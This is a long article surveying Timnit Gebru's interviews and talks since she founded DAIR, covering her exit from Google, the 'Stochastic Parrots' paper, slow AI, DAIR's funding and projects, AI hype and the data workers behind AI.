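# Timnit Gebru's interviews and public talks since founding DAIR

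## Who Timnit Gebru is and how she came to be interviewed so often

Timnit Gebru is an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence affects the people it is used on. She co-led a research team on the ethics of AI at Google until December 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a research paper. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent nonprofit, and journalists and podcast hosts have sought her out ever since. She tells them that companies should build AI more slowly and that researchers need money that doesn't come from those companies. She also argues that talk of machines surpassing or destroying humanity mostly helps the people who sell the machines. Her interviewers tend to assume that the audience already knows about the paper and the dispute with Google, and many of them cover both in a sentence.

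### Stanford, Black in AI and the face-analysis study

Gebru earned two degrees in electrical engineering at Stanford and designed circuits and signal-processing algorithms for Apple products, including the first iPad, according to History of Data Science. Her doctorate, also from Stanford, was in computer vision, the field of writing programs that work out what an image contains. Machine learning, in which programs pick up patterns from many examples instead of following hand-written rules, was then taking over the field. In *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*, an episode of Paris Marx's podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Gebru recalled that there was no hype when she started her PhD and an explosion of it two years later. She had never called herself an "AI researcher" before the label became common.

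She says she began to focus on the technology's harms around 2015 and 2016. At one international conference she counted five Black people among 5,500 attendees. She heard Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, describe face-detection tools that found her friends' faces but missed her own until she put on a white mask. She also read an investigation by the news organization ProPublica into software that American courts used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software was more likely to rate Black people "high risk," as Billy Perrigo recounts in TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022). Gebru told Marx that she went to school and conferences with the people who build such systems, and knew how they answered when she brought up police brutality.

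Around the same time, partly out of anger at the founding of OpenAI, she wrote an article that she never published. OpenAI, which now makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit that promised to protect humanity from dangerous AI. Gebru wrote that she worried about the "homogeneous, one-dimensional group of men" building AI, not about "rogue machines taking over." She therefore doubted warnings of extinction some years before her quarrel with Google.

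In 2016 she cofounded Black in AI, a nonprofit that works to bring more Black researchers into the field and make them more visible. The group also led to her next job, at Google. She told MIT Technology Review that Samy Bengio and Jeff Dean, two senior figures in the company's AI research, came to the group's 2017 workshop and suggested that she work for them.

First, though, she spent a period at Microsoft, where she and Buolamwini finished the study that made them both well known. *Gender Shades*, published in 2018, tested commercial face-analysis systems, including Microsoft's and IBM's, and compared error rates between groups of people sorted by skin tone and gender. The results were nearly perfect for white faces, much worse for darker ones, and worst for Black women. A single average would have hidden the problem. For example, if dark-skinned women appeared in one test picture out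 of twenty and a system failed on a third of those pictures, its overall error rate would rise by less than two percentage points. TIME attributes the gap to training data with many pictures of white men and few of Black women, and reports that IBM and Microsoft had to update their data sets afterward.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru joined Google in September 2018 to lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Two years later OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model. Such models are trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write and answer questions. Gebru told Marx that Google's managers wanted to know why their model was not the biggest, while engineers kept asking her team about possible ethical problems. She asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether there was a paper she could send them. There was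 none, so they wrote one with Mitchell and others. Bender supplied the phrase "stochastic parrots" to describe programs that repeat likely combinations of words from their training text. "Stochastic" means governed by chance.

Three warnings from "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recur in the later interviews. The first is that the computing needed to train a large model uses a lot of energy, and the people who suffer the environmental damage are seldom the ones who benefit, which Gebru calls environmental racism. The second concerns the billions of words that companies collected from the internet to train their models. The paper argues that this quantity of text does not bring a diversity of viewpoints, because racist and misogynistic opinions are overrepresented online. The third is that readers will mistake fluent output for the words of a person. None of these warnings depends on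 the parrot comparison, the most disputable part of the paper, because a model could reason well and still use a lot of electricity, absorb the prejudices in its training text and pass for a human being.

### The dispute with Google

In November 2020, a week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering at Google Research, told Gebru to either retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply to the objections she had been able to gather. By Gebru's account, Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had done one or the other.

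The dispute over whether Gebru quit centers on what she wrote next. She told TIME that she refused to retract the paper and offered to remove the names only if Google fully disclosed its objections and told her who had raised them. Otherwise, she would quit after settling unfinished business with her team. She separately emailed women colleagues in Google's AI division, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices." On December 2, Google replied that it could not meet her conditions and was accepting her resignation. It said she had to leave immediately because her email to colleagues was not how it expected a manager to behave.

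Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. By her account, she had made a conditional threat to leave at a later date, and Wikipedia's *Timnit Gebru* records her position that a threat is not a formal offer. "Resigned" seems incomplete because Google picked the date she left, but "fired for writing a paper" leaves out her ultimatum. TWIML AI Podcast's *Daring to DAIR* (2022) uses the joke word "resignated," while Amanpour & Co.'s *Fmr. Google Insider on Whistleblowers, Unions and AI Bias* gives both versions.

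Google and Gebru also disagree about the paper itself. Google said it left out the company's safeguards against bias and its gains in energy efficiency, and Dean, by then the head of Google AI, complained that Gebru and her co-authors had submitted it without waiting for internal review, according to Wikipedia. Gebru answered that the paper had 128 citations and that she had sought comments from people who build language models and from people likely to disagree with her. She objected most to letting an anonymous group of senior managers stop a publication, which she did not regard as peer review. She also said she still planned to incorporate the outside comments before release, so by her own account the draft was unfinished.

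Hosts often give a simpler account of Gebru's firing from Google than she did. Democracy Now! introduces *Deep Unlearning* (2026) by saying that Google fired her for writing the paper. The Family Action Network, which organizes public talks, attributes the firing to her complaints about workplace discrimination. Two weeks after the firing, Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she did not think it was only about the paper and that she was still trying to work out what had happened.

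By then more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition in her support. Google fired Mitchell three months later. The affair made Gebru famous well beyond her field. Marx, a technology writer, told her on air that he had not known her name before it.

### DAIR and the interviews

Gebru announced DAIR on December 2, 2021, exactly a year after she left Google. Its purpose, according to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), is to "counter Big Tech's pervasive influence" on how people research, build and use AI. The institute promises "community-rooted" research, led by people who live in and stay in the communities it concerns. Charitable foundations provided the first $3.7 million. In a launch-day interview with Wired, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021), Gebru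 said she was done "fighting from the inside." In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2022), she added the more practical reason that she expected large technology companies to blacklist her.

For the first few months, interviewers asked mostly about Google and the new institute. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, they asked about AI hype, by which Gebru means claims that exaggerate what the systems do and benefit those who make them. The boldest claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

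Gebru received many interview requests in 2026. She described her own field as "corporate-driven and sloppy" in Scientific American's *Timnit Gebru*. Democracy Now! interviewed her in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), republished under Amy Goodman's byline as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026). In that interview she accused AI executives of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. A month later she discussed data centers and the promise of "superintelligence" with the journalist Gil Duran in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (2026).

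| Date | Outlet and interviewer | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2021 | Wired, as reported by SiliconANGLE | The launch of DAIR |
| January 18, 2022 | TIME, Billy Perrigo | Her career, the exit from Google, plans for DAIR |
| March 27, 2022 | Associated Press, in Fortune | Why she founded DAIR |
| April 18, 2022 | TWIML AI Podcast | Leaving Google; DAIR's goals and scope |
| Undated, while DAIR was new | Amanpour & Co. | Whistleblowers, unions and bias |
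| Undated, after ChatGPT's release | Tech Won’t Save Us, Paris Marx | AI hype and who answers for harm |
| June 16, 2026 | Scientific American, Megha Satyanarayana | Independent research |
| August 13, 2026 | Democracy Now! | Hype and racial bias |
| October 1, 2026 | Democracy Now!, Amy Goodman | Extinction warnings and regulatory capture |
| November 5, 2026 | The Nerd Reich, Gil Duran | Chatbots, data centers, "superintelligence" |

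Interviews like these show what Gebru argues and how her argument has changed over five years. Judging whether she is right requires evidence from outside the interviews and considering the views of people who disagree with her.

### Lists, a prize and a book

Gebru had public recognition before she founded DAIR. In 2021, Fortune put her on its list of world leaders as cofounder of Black in AI (*Timnit Gebru*, 2021), and Nature named her one of ten people who shaped science that year.

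Time magazine has listed her twice. In 2022 she was in the "innovators" group of the Time 100, its annual list of influential people, along with the actress Zendaya (93Q Country, 2022). Safiya Noble wrote the entry, which the Ethiopian news site Addis Insight reprinted as *Timnit Geberu among Time 100 most influential person* (2022). Noble, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and author of *Algorithms of Oppression*, calls Gebru "a truth teller" and credits her with showing the limits of facial recognition and exposing racial disparities in the technology industry. Noble had also advised Gebru on DAIR's launch, as CS&S, the nonprofit that houses the institute, had announced a few months earlier. The entry is best read as a colleague's tribute. Noble writes that Google fired Gebru and leaves out the company's version, which Time's own reporter had included that January.

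Gebru's second listing came on September 7, 2023, when TIME published its first list of the most influential people in AI, which Jacobs (2023) introduced in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*. *Technology and Society Grantees Included in TIME Magazine's 100 Most Influential People* (Perkins, 2023) places her among the "thinkers." Her entry, TIME's *Timnit Gebru* (2023), still opens with bias in language models, but most of it is about two newer interests, the badly paid workers on whom AI companies depend and the beliefs of the people trying to build AGI. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for those beliefs, which covers seven linked ideologies from transhumanism to longtermism.

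Gebru was named a recipient of the Right Livelihood Award, often nicknamed the "alternative Nobel," on September 30, 2026. The Swedish-German philanthropist Jakob von Uexkull created the award in 1980, and its organizers chose the 2026 recipients from 200 nominations from 72 countries, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) honors Gebru for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for her part in developing technology "rooted in justice, lived experience and human agency." The other laureates were Jalila Haider, a human rights lawyer in Pakistan; the Rural Women's Assembly, a movement of small farmers in Southern Africa; and the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association. Democracy Now! released its interview with Gebru on October 1, the day after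 she was named.

Gebru also has a book coming out, *Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*. Simon & Schuster describes it as "part memoir and part manifesto" and lists it for February 16, 2027; Verso lists the British edition for March 2. According to Brittle Paper (2026), it follows her from a childhood belief that science and mathematics were safely objective, through Stanford, Apple, Microsoft and Google, to the view that technology carried the same prejudices she had met elsewhere. When the publisher bought the book in July 2024, it was called *The View from Somewhere* and was due in fall 2026, according to Publishers Weekly's *One Signal Heeds Gebru’s AI Clarion Call* (2024). The old title echoes her remark, made within two weeks of leaving Google, that students of science learn to take "the view from nowhere" and that she thought they should do the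 exact opposite.

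## The launch interviews: slower AI and research independent of large companies

In November 2021, a few weeks before she launched DAIR, Gebru spoke at Wired's RE:WIRED conference. According to Wired's summary, her central point was that AI needs to slow down. She said researchers hadn't had time to think about how it should be built "because we're always just putting out fires." The name "slow AI" comes from the headline of an IEEE Spectrum interview the following spring, *Timnit Gebru Is Building a Slow AI Movement* (2022). The name covers two demands: that developers take longer over each system, and that they first ask whether anyone needs it.

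### What to ask before building

Gebru blames the speed of AI development on incentives. At RE:WIRED, she recalled that her team had to ask colleagues to stop and think about the drawbacks and the alternatives during the race for bigger language models that followed GPT-3. Slowing down costs a company money because it has to spend more on safety or hold products back. She didn't expect companies to slow down out of goodwill.

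In a May 2022 talk at Stanford's Center for African Studies, Gebru traced much of AI to military research. Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru: Ethical AI Requires Institutional and Structural Change* (2022) compares the usual way of developing AI to building a tank, selling it commercially and then asking whether it could be adapted for farming. "Let's not build a tank in the first place," Gebru said. She wants developers to start with the people a system will affect, and to be willing to drop the project. DAIR likewise promises on its website to look for beneficial uses of AI and to "block it when it creates more harm than good."

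Alex Hanna, a sociologist who left Google to become DAIR's director of research, gave a somewhat different reason for going slowly. She told Spectrum that she was "not necessarily" thinking in terms of the precautionary principle, which holds that a new technology should be held back until there is good evidence that it is safe. She wanted technology that works for people, and thought AI researchers were acting like people with a big hammer who see everything as a nail. A community may need something other than AI. In *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, a joint interview with Gebru in Communications of the ACM, Hanna added that consent and accuracy aren't enough. People might agree to let a company train a system on their data to recognize darker-skinned women, and somebody could still use that system in racist or sexist ways.

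In *Through to Thriving*, a Tech Policy Press podcast series, Gebru told Navaroli (2025) about a project that follows this order of questions. DAIR and an organization called Whose Knowledge? started from Wikipedia, which Gebru considers nearly useless in many languages. Some of its editors in those languages said they lacked spell checkers, keyboards and speech-to-text tools. The researchers planned to work on those tools, then wondered whether a written encyclopedia suited cultures that pass on knowledge by speech. They went back to studying what form the archive should take, perhaps one that people could edit by talking. The question is sensible, but pursuing it may mean that editors who asked for a spell checker wait longer to get one, and Gebru talks much less about the harms of delay than about those of haste.

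### "One year instead of one week"

Her most concrete account of slow development comes from Google. She told Marx on Tech Won't Save Us about "Model Cards," a paper led by her colleague Margaret Mitchell, which proposed that developers publish a document with every model they release. The document would state the model's intended task, its test results, and the ethical problems that might arise once other people used it. Gebru thought this was ordinary and said that no engineer would put out a product without extensive testing and documentation.

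Because Gebru presented such papers as good engineering, companies and engineers didn't oppose them, but she told Marx that they were "super political." If a company could make $100 from a week's work, Gebru would have it "spend one year instead of one week" on the product to allow for more tests, and hire more people to do them. The company would then take a year to earn the same $100 and have more people to pay. The tests may also show that it shouldn't release the product at all. Her own team had to work out how its members could earn promotions for that kind of result, since "we stopped you from releasing five products" is hard to present as an achievement.

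The figures are only illustrative, but they show how a company could adopt model cards without slowing down. Filling in a card takes little time if the company reports only the tests it has already run. It would spend most of Gebru's extra year running new tests and acting on the results.

She holds training data to the same standard. When Spectrum's interviewer raised the common reply that data sets are too hard to improve, Gebru asked whether we would have cars if safe ones were too hard to build. She told Marx that an undocumented data set is like a restaurant dish whose cook can't tell you what is in it, and that developers who find their data too big to document shouldn't use it. Hanna pointed out that ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, had been available for about ten years before people began to examine its contents closely. Taken literally, Gebru's rule would go well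 beyond slowing companies down and stop them from training language models on most of the internet.

### Why she thinks laws come too late

Gebru wants the law to require testing that companies won't do voluntarily. In Associated Press' *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), she asked for a law under which technology companies "have to prove to us that they're not causing harms." She said that citizens instead had to prove that a product hurt them, and that by the time anyone discussed regulation, the company was selling something else. Drug companies, by contrast, face punishment for failing to look for harm.

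This is close to the precautionary principle that Hanna had set aside, and stricter than some of Gebru's other comparisons. She told Communications of the ACM that makers of food, toys, cars and medicine "all have to warn people about potential harms," but a warning label is much easier to produce than proof of safety. Medicine is the closest match to what she is asking for, but a trial tests one drug for one condition. People can ask a chatbot about anything, so it isn't obvious what its maker would have to prove. Gebru accepts this but draws the opposite conclusion from the companies. In an interview that the AI Now Institute published ahead of the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, she said that a system without a well-defined task is "never going to be safe."

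She complains that reactive laws "don't slow anyone down." While legislators write rules for a product already known to be harmful, its makers move on to one the rules don't cover, and their critics have spent years documenting the old one. She told Marx that it was like regulating horse carriages after the companies had built cars and redesigned the cities around them. Legislators were still asking her about face recognition when the industry had moved on to image generators. She therefore wants governments to slow companies down and pay people to build something else.

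One of her examples has since weakened. She worried in the same period that the European Union's AI Act would exempt general-purpose models, but the version adopted in 2024 puts duties on their makers. She has also argued that existing laws could do a lot. In Ford Foundation's *Making AI systems more just with Hilary Pennington and Dr. Timnit Gebru*, recorded in 2023, she said that regulators should enforce the rules against worker exploitation and union busting, with penalties large enough to deter. She said regulators need to understand only what an AI system does to people, not how it works. If penalties deter, a law that punishes companies after they cause harm can also slow them down beforehand. Her better-supported complaint is that the agencies have too few staff to make the penalties credible.

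### Independence from companies, armies and universities

Gebru said in WIRED's *Ex-Googler Timnit Gebru Starts Her Own AI Research Center* (2021) that she wanted DAIR to be an example of an independent institution whose researchers have different incentives. Google had placed new checks on its researchers' topics after the dispute over her paper. A Google spokesperson declined to comment on DAIR but pointed WIRED to a report that counted more than 500 Google papers on "responsible innovation" since 2018. That count doesn't address Gebru's objection, which concerns the papers a company stops.

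She also ruled out military funding. She said at RE:WIRED that DAIR's goal was neither to make Google richer nor to help the Defense Department "kill more people more efficiently." She is troubled that universities reward researchers for publishing quickly. She told Communications of the ACM that research becomes less ethical when the goal is another paper, and that some useful work is very hard to publish in computer science.

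Her example was DAIR's first project, led by Raesetje Sefala, a researcher in South Africa. Sefala's main innovation was a method for building a set of labeled aerial images, a kind of work that computer scientists tend to value less than a new algorithm. The images show the boundaries of townships, the areas to which apartheid governments confined nonwhite people, and how the land around them has changed. WIRED reported an early finding that most of the vacant land built on between 2011 and 2017 in one densely populated region, once restricted to nonwhite people, became wealthy residential neighborhoods. Gebru hopes that township residents can use such findings to show how their living conditions compare with those in the suburbs.

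Sefala grew up in a township herself, which is what DAIR means by community-rooted research. "Distributed" was the first word Gebru thought of when planning the institute, because she wanted people around the world to influence AI without moving to California. She told the Stanford audience about a Moroccan colleague at Google who tried, without success, to warn the company that his government was using social media to harass journalists. At DAIR, such a person would set the research agenda. Meron Estifanos, a refugee advocate with no technical training in AI, is a research fellow there. Gebru said researchers would normally "extract her knowledge" and publish it under their own names, whereas DAIR pays her and puts her name on the work.

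This arrangement is fairer, and Gebru has some evidence that it also changes the research. A former Amazon delivery driver on DAIR's staff estimated how much the company owed its drivers in unpaid wages, a question Gebru says she would never have thought to ask. Another colleague supports Bitcoin because refugees have found it useful, though most of the institute is skeptical. A researcher from a community still can't speak for everyone in it, and may be reluctant to publish something that embarrasses it. The interviews don't cover how DAIR handles that.

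### Who pays for DAIR

DAIR launched with $3.7 million and named its funders as the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations. The Rockefeller Foundation also lists a grant for setting up the institute but doesn't give the amount. MacArthur has continued its funding, and reports $2.25 million in general operating and flexible support since 2023. MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists an $800,000 award in 2025 for 22 months, or about $36,000 a month.

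Communications of the ACM asked Gebru how free she was, given that technology executives support or even lead many philanthropic organizations. She replied that most of DAIR's grants were unrestricted. She also said she didn't know how long they would last, didn't want to start catering to a particular group of funders, and hoped "to get to a point where we are relatively independent."

Unrestricted money solves the problem she had at Google, where a vice president could order her to withdraw a paper. A foundation that has already given DAIR such a grant can't do that, but it can decline to renew the grant if it dislikes the work. Gebru has been close to her funders from the start. She told Ford's Hilary Pennington that she had called Eric Sears at MacArthur to ask whether "distributed" sounded all right as a name. None of this shows that a foundation has influenced DAIR's findings.

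Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021) reported that DAIR eventually hoped to earn money from consulting on AI ethics. Gebru later said there were no concrete plans for this. If technology companies became clients, DAIR would depend on the businesses it studies. In 2026, Gebru told Scientific American that the first thing American science needs is funding separate from corporations and the military. "The funding needs to come from a different place," she said, but she did not specify a source.

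### Small tools for particular people

At Stanford, Gebru said she was "totally against" the push for generality in machine learning. She told Communications of the ACM that developers who begin by asking whether a method generalizes end up with something that works well for nobody. She recommended "Against Scale," a paper by Hanna and Tina Park, and argued that people should do something useful in one place and let others copy it.

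Gebru set out the engineering argument most fully in the AI Now interview. A speech recognizer should turn speech into the same words as text, so anyone can check it, whereas a chatbot can take any input and produce any output. As a warning, she cited Whisper, an OpenAI program that transcribes and translates speech. Doctors have used it for patient notes, and it sometimes adds text that nobody said. She recalled a case in which it transcribed a harmless remark as a story about a man with a knife killing people. Older speech recognizers made mistakes, she said, but didn't add whole passages. The example only partly supports her argument, since Whisper also has a fairly well-defined task. It suggests that how developers build and train a system matters, as well as how many tasks they give it.

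Gebru's favorite alternative is Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which AnitaB.org's *Maybe These Systems Shouldn't Exist* describes as a small Māori radio station that developed its own language technology. Gebru says it collects recordings to help revive the Māori language, and that speakers are eager to contribute because they know the purpose. When an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku refused, saying its work had to serve the Māori people first. It pointed out that English speakers had beaten the language out of its members' grandparents and now wanted to sell it back to them.

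Te Hiku also built its own computing cluster, a sort of miniature data center, and DAIR decided to do the same. Gebru said $400,000 would buy equipment that would cost almost $2 million a year to rent from a cloud company. At those prices, the cluster would pay for itself in under three months if the machines were kept busy. She didn't say whether the $400,000 includes electricity and maintenance.

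Te Hiku is good evidence that a small organization can keep control of its data, but Gebru doesn't compare the accuracy of its Māori transcription tools with that of a large company's model. Her example of quality is Lesan, a translation startup for Ethiopian and Eritrean languages cofounded by Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a DAIR fellow. After Meta announced a model for 200 languages, 55 of them African, a potential investor told Hadgu that his company was going to die. Gebru told Marx that Hadgu examined Meta's data and found "complete gibberish" for some languages with more than 100 million speakers.

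The MacArthur Foundation says that Lesan's Amharic and Tigrinya system "has been demonstrated to outperform" Google Translate and Microsoft Translator. It credits Lesan's practice of paying speakers of different dialects for material that isn't online. But the foundation funds DAIR, gives no scores, and doesn't describe the test. The result is plausible, because a company that hires Tigrinya speakers should notice mistakes that Google misses. The comparison doesn't cover the newest general-purpose language models, which have improved quickly.

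Gebru says that a company that adds languages will get worse at each one. Developers of multilingual models argue that adding languages improves performance in those with little written text, because the model can reuse what it has learned from related languages. One of DAIR's own partners, the Ghanaian company Khaya.ai, also complicates her claim because it offers tools in more than 30 languages.

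Khaya.ai and Lesan belong to the Huniki Federation, which DAIR formed with African partners because customers kept telling small companies to come back when they covered more languages. In a federation, each company can concentrate on the languages it knows, share data with the others and offer customers a single point of access. Huniki's members are working on Twi, Ewe, Dagbani, Amharic and isiZulu, among others. The federation was still settling its membership rules when MacArthur described it.

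### An internet for grandmothers

The federation partly grew out of "An Internet for Our Elders," an essay by Gebru, Hanna and Hadgu. Gebru's grandmother spoke only Tigrinya and couldn't read or write. Gebru told Navaroli that her grandmother should have had tools that suited her as she was, whereas technology companies would say that she needed to learn digital literacy before they could help her. Gebru compared the internet to the car, which people must learn to drive, and preferred the bus, which an old woman with a cane can simply board.

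The comparison also shows that her concern has moved from making a technology safe to who chose it in the first place. In a 2017 TED talk, she used seat belts as her example because car companies resisted them for years before they became normal. She told Navaroli that she would now talk about how cars came to dominate transportation and whose idea that was. She was still discussing the subject in March 2026, when she talked about "alternative AI futures" in *Can AI be rebuilt to serve communities?*, an episode of the podcast Looks Like New.

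### Can a small institute slow anyone down?

TIME noted that DAIR's first budget could fund only a handful of studies. Pennington told Gebru that she looked like David facing Goliath. Gebru agreed that it sometimes felt that way, since DAIR didn't have "the $10 billion that OpenAI just received from Microsoft," which is about 2,700 times DAIR's starting funds. But she said that collective power is the biggest form of power, and that societies have rejected things before once enough people were fed up with them. She called DAIR's continued existence its "first win."

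In later interviews she relies more on the idea that groups will imitate one another. Te Hiku inspired DAIR's cluster, DAIR hopes to inspire somebody else, and she told Navaroli that movements spread this way. She also wants funders to let small groups build prototypes that fail. She said that when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, fails, "he takes the whole world with him."

This is a reasonable plan for producing alternatives, but a Tigrinya translator doesn't force OpenAI to slow down. That would take laws or a large public refusal, and her best example of a refusal is mixed. She told the Associated Press in 2022 that a number of cities had banned police from using face recognition, but said in the same answer that governments were using more of it, especially in war and at borders.

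## Three conversations on Tech Won't Save Us: hype, responsibility and present harms

Paris Marx interviewed Gebru on Tech Won't Save Us in January 2023, January 2024 and March 2025, and put "AI hype" in the title of all three episodes. In the first, released weeks after ChatGPT made chatbots famous, Gebru explained how exaggeration about chatbots helps the companies that sell them. They discussed the war in Gaza in 2024 and the rivalry between governments in 2025. Throughout the series, she complains that people who marvel at the technology forget to ask who built it and who is harmed by it.

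### A brand name for several fields

Marx began their 2023 conversation by asking what "artificial intelligence" means. Gebru, who earned her doctorate in a lab with AI in its name, said she thinks of it first as a brand. She sees it as covering many research fields, including computer vision, robotics and natural language processing, which covers programs that transcribe or translate. All of these fields can use machine learning. One type of machine learning, deep learning, has become so common that people treat its name and "AI" as synonyms. Gebru remembered when deep learning was unpopular. In 2012 Yann LeCun, one of its pioneers, wrote an open letter to computer vision researchers complaining that they kept rejecting his papers.

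She blames researchers as well as companies for the confusion. Researchers use what she calls "aspirational naming": a "neural network" needn't work like a brain, and "computer vision" doesn't mean that a computer sees. She thinks "natural language processing" is a sensible name but doubts that it impresses anyone. People also replace old names with newer ones, and she says much of what they now call AI used to be called "big data." She made a similar case in *It's All Marketing*, a podcast interview with AnitaB.org.

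The label does mislead people when a success in one field makes them trust a product from another. But the fields are harder to tell apart now than they were in 2023, because a single large model can work with text, images and speech. Gebru explained this merger on Ethan Zuckerman's podcast, Reimagining the Internet. She said that researchers once treated language models as components of other systems, and doubted that companies would have made them so large, or turned them into all-purpose chatbots, if they hadn't been trying to build AGI.

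### "It seems like a God to me"

Gebru told Marx that she doesn't know what AGI is and that "it seems like a God to me." She summarized the idea as getting God if you build it the right way and the devil if you build it the wrong way. In her view, the people who believe in it are the loudest in the field and have the most money, so they can make whatever they build look like AGI or a step toward it. "Nobody said: Go build us a God," she complained, and she resents them for setting everyone else's priorities.

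The lack of a definition of AGI is a problem. "The full range of human cognitive abilities" doesn't specify which humans, or how reliably a system has to match them, so an executive can announce that AGI is near with little risk of being proved wrong. But a vague goal doesn't prevent progress. Researchers can measure whether a system solves harder problems than it did last year, just as a coach can time a sprint without defining athletic ability.

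Comparing AGI to a god also makes it too easy to dismiss. In November 2026 Gebru told Duran that she was still explaining to the press that "magical machine gods don't exist." When reporters ask how she knows, she says they should be asking someone else. She is right that whoever predicts such a machine should supply the evidence. But a system could do most of a programmer's job without being close to omniscient, and her answer doesn't cover that case.

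### "It's you that's the problem"

Of the arguments from 2023, the one about blame has held up best. When a company describes its product as having its own agency, and as so capable that nobody can be sure what it will do, the audience watches the product instead of the company. If something goes wrong, the harm looks like the machine's doing, or at least like something its makers couldn't have foreseen. People stop asking about the developer, the business that used the system and the regulator that allowed it. Gebru replies that the system is still "an artifact that people are building and deploying." Some people build it and others benefit or suffer from it, and holding anyone accountable means keeping both groups in view.

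Gebru was blunter that May in an interview with the Guardian, which Pringle (2023) covered for Fortune in *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a 'gold rush'*. She said the theory that language models could one day think for themselves "ascribes agency to a tool rather ..." She imagined a developer protesting that the tool is super-powerful and nobody knows what it will do. "Well, no—it's you that's the problem," she answered, because the developer gave it those characteristics for profit.

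Companies can also shift responsibility to their customers. Gebru told Marx that OpenAI promoted its chatbot as godlike and might then escape liability by telling people not to use it for anything high-risk. Someone who believed the promotion and used the chatbot for mental health care would be held responsible for the result. She suggested to Zuckerman that ordinary rules against deceptive business practices should cover this. She had seen a tweet about a doctor who assumed a chatbot's diagnosis was accurate. She also remembered reading in OpenAI's documentation that a model understood language, with no mention of which languages. It didn't work at all in Tigrinya, her mother's language.

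Gebru's moral point would hold even if she conceded that some AI systems act on their own. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable for what it does precisely because nobody can predict it, and a company that calls its product unpredictable has given a reason to be held to a stricter standard. Her claim that talk of agency lets companies escape responsibility is harder to establish. She told Zuckerman that legislators were discussing extinction instead of labor and data protection, but she didn't name a court or regulator that had excused a company because its system seemed to act on its own.

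### The people who clean up the output

Gebru told Marx that anyone impressed by these machines should look at the "armies of exploited laborers" behind them. Services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk popularized this work by letting researchers pay strangers pennies for small tasks, such as labeling a picture. Other companies have since raised billions by outsourcing such tasks.

She described one such job on Reimagining the Internet. Chatbots trained on text from the internet sometimes produce violent or abusive language, so workers read their outputs one by one and mark which are toxic. Engineers use those labels to train a filter for the chatbot, so that users see fairly polite text. Gebru doubts that these workers think the system is intelligent, since they see "how the sausage is made."

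DAIR helps run the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. Its partners are the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin, according to Dachwitz in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*. The project started in July 2024 with 15 workers from countries including Kenya, Venezuela and Syria, and Gebru moderated the launch panel. It now lists 19 workers, who have published essays, comics, documentaries and podcasts. One of them, Botlhokwa Ranta, made a zine about women who moderate content. Nineteen workers are too few to show how common a problem is, but they can question colleagues who might not talk to an outside researcher.

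Larger studies suggest that the problems are widespread. Raymond (2026) surveyed nearly 700 data workers in Egypt and found that they earned an average of 2,793 Egyptian pounds (about $59) a month from online platforms, while the minimum wage was 7,000 pounds ($147). Three out of four depended on the platforms to pay their bills. Scale AI, a large American supplier of data work, told AFP (2025) that its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. It also said it warns workers about disturbing material, lets them stop a task and runs an anonymous support hotline.

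Those accounts don't necessarily conflict. Someone can earn a fair rate for two hours and spend the rest of the day looking for the next task, so it's hard to tell from an hourly rate whether anyone can live on the job. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, lists unpaid work among the common problems data workers face, along with low pay and mental trauma.

It is less clear that hype hides these people. SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, gives another explanation. AI developers get much of the work done through intermediary firms, with so much secrecy that outsiders can hardly assess the conditions. SOMO had to piece together the supply chain from press reports, union statements and company publications. Subcontracting would conceal the workers even if nobody exaggerated what AI can do, though hype may help explain why so few customers ask about them.

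Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers in Kenya are seeking accountability for what they describe as exploitative conditions. Others have formed the Data Labelers Association. Koebler (2026) found in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Kenyans were still doing underpaid work on AI training, moderation and sex chatbots in March 2026, so three years of rapid progress hadn't made them unnecessary.

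### Gaza and Google's contract with Israel

By the time of the second episode, *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, Israel had been at war in Gaza for three months. Marx (2024) listed the technology industry's relationship to the war among its subjects. The episode notes link to 972 Magazine's reporting on Israel's use of AI to increase its number of targets. Gebru recommended further reading, including *The Palestine Laboratory* by Antony Loewenstein, and mentioned the campaign No Tech for Apartheid.

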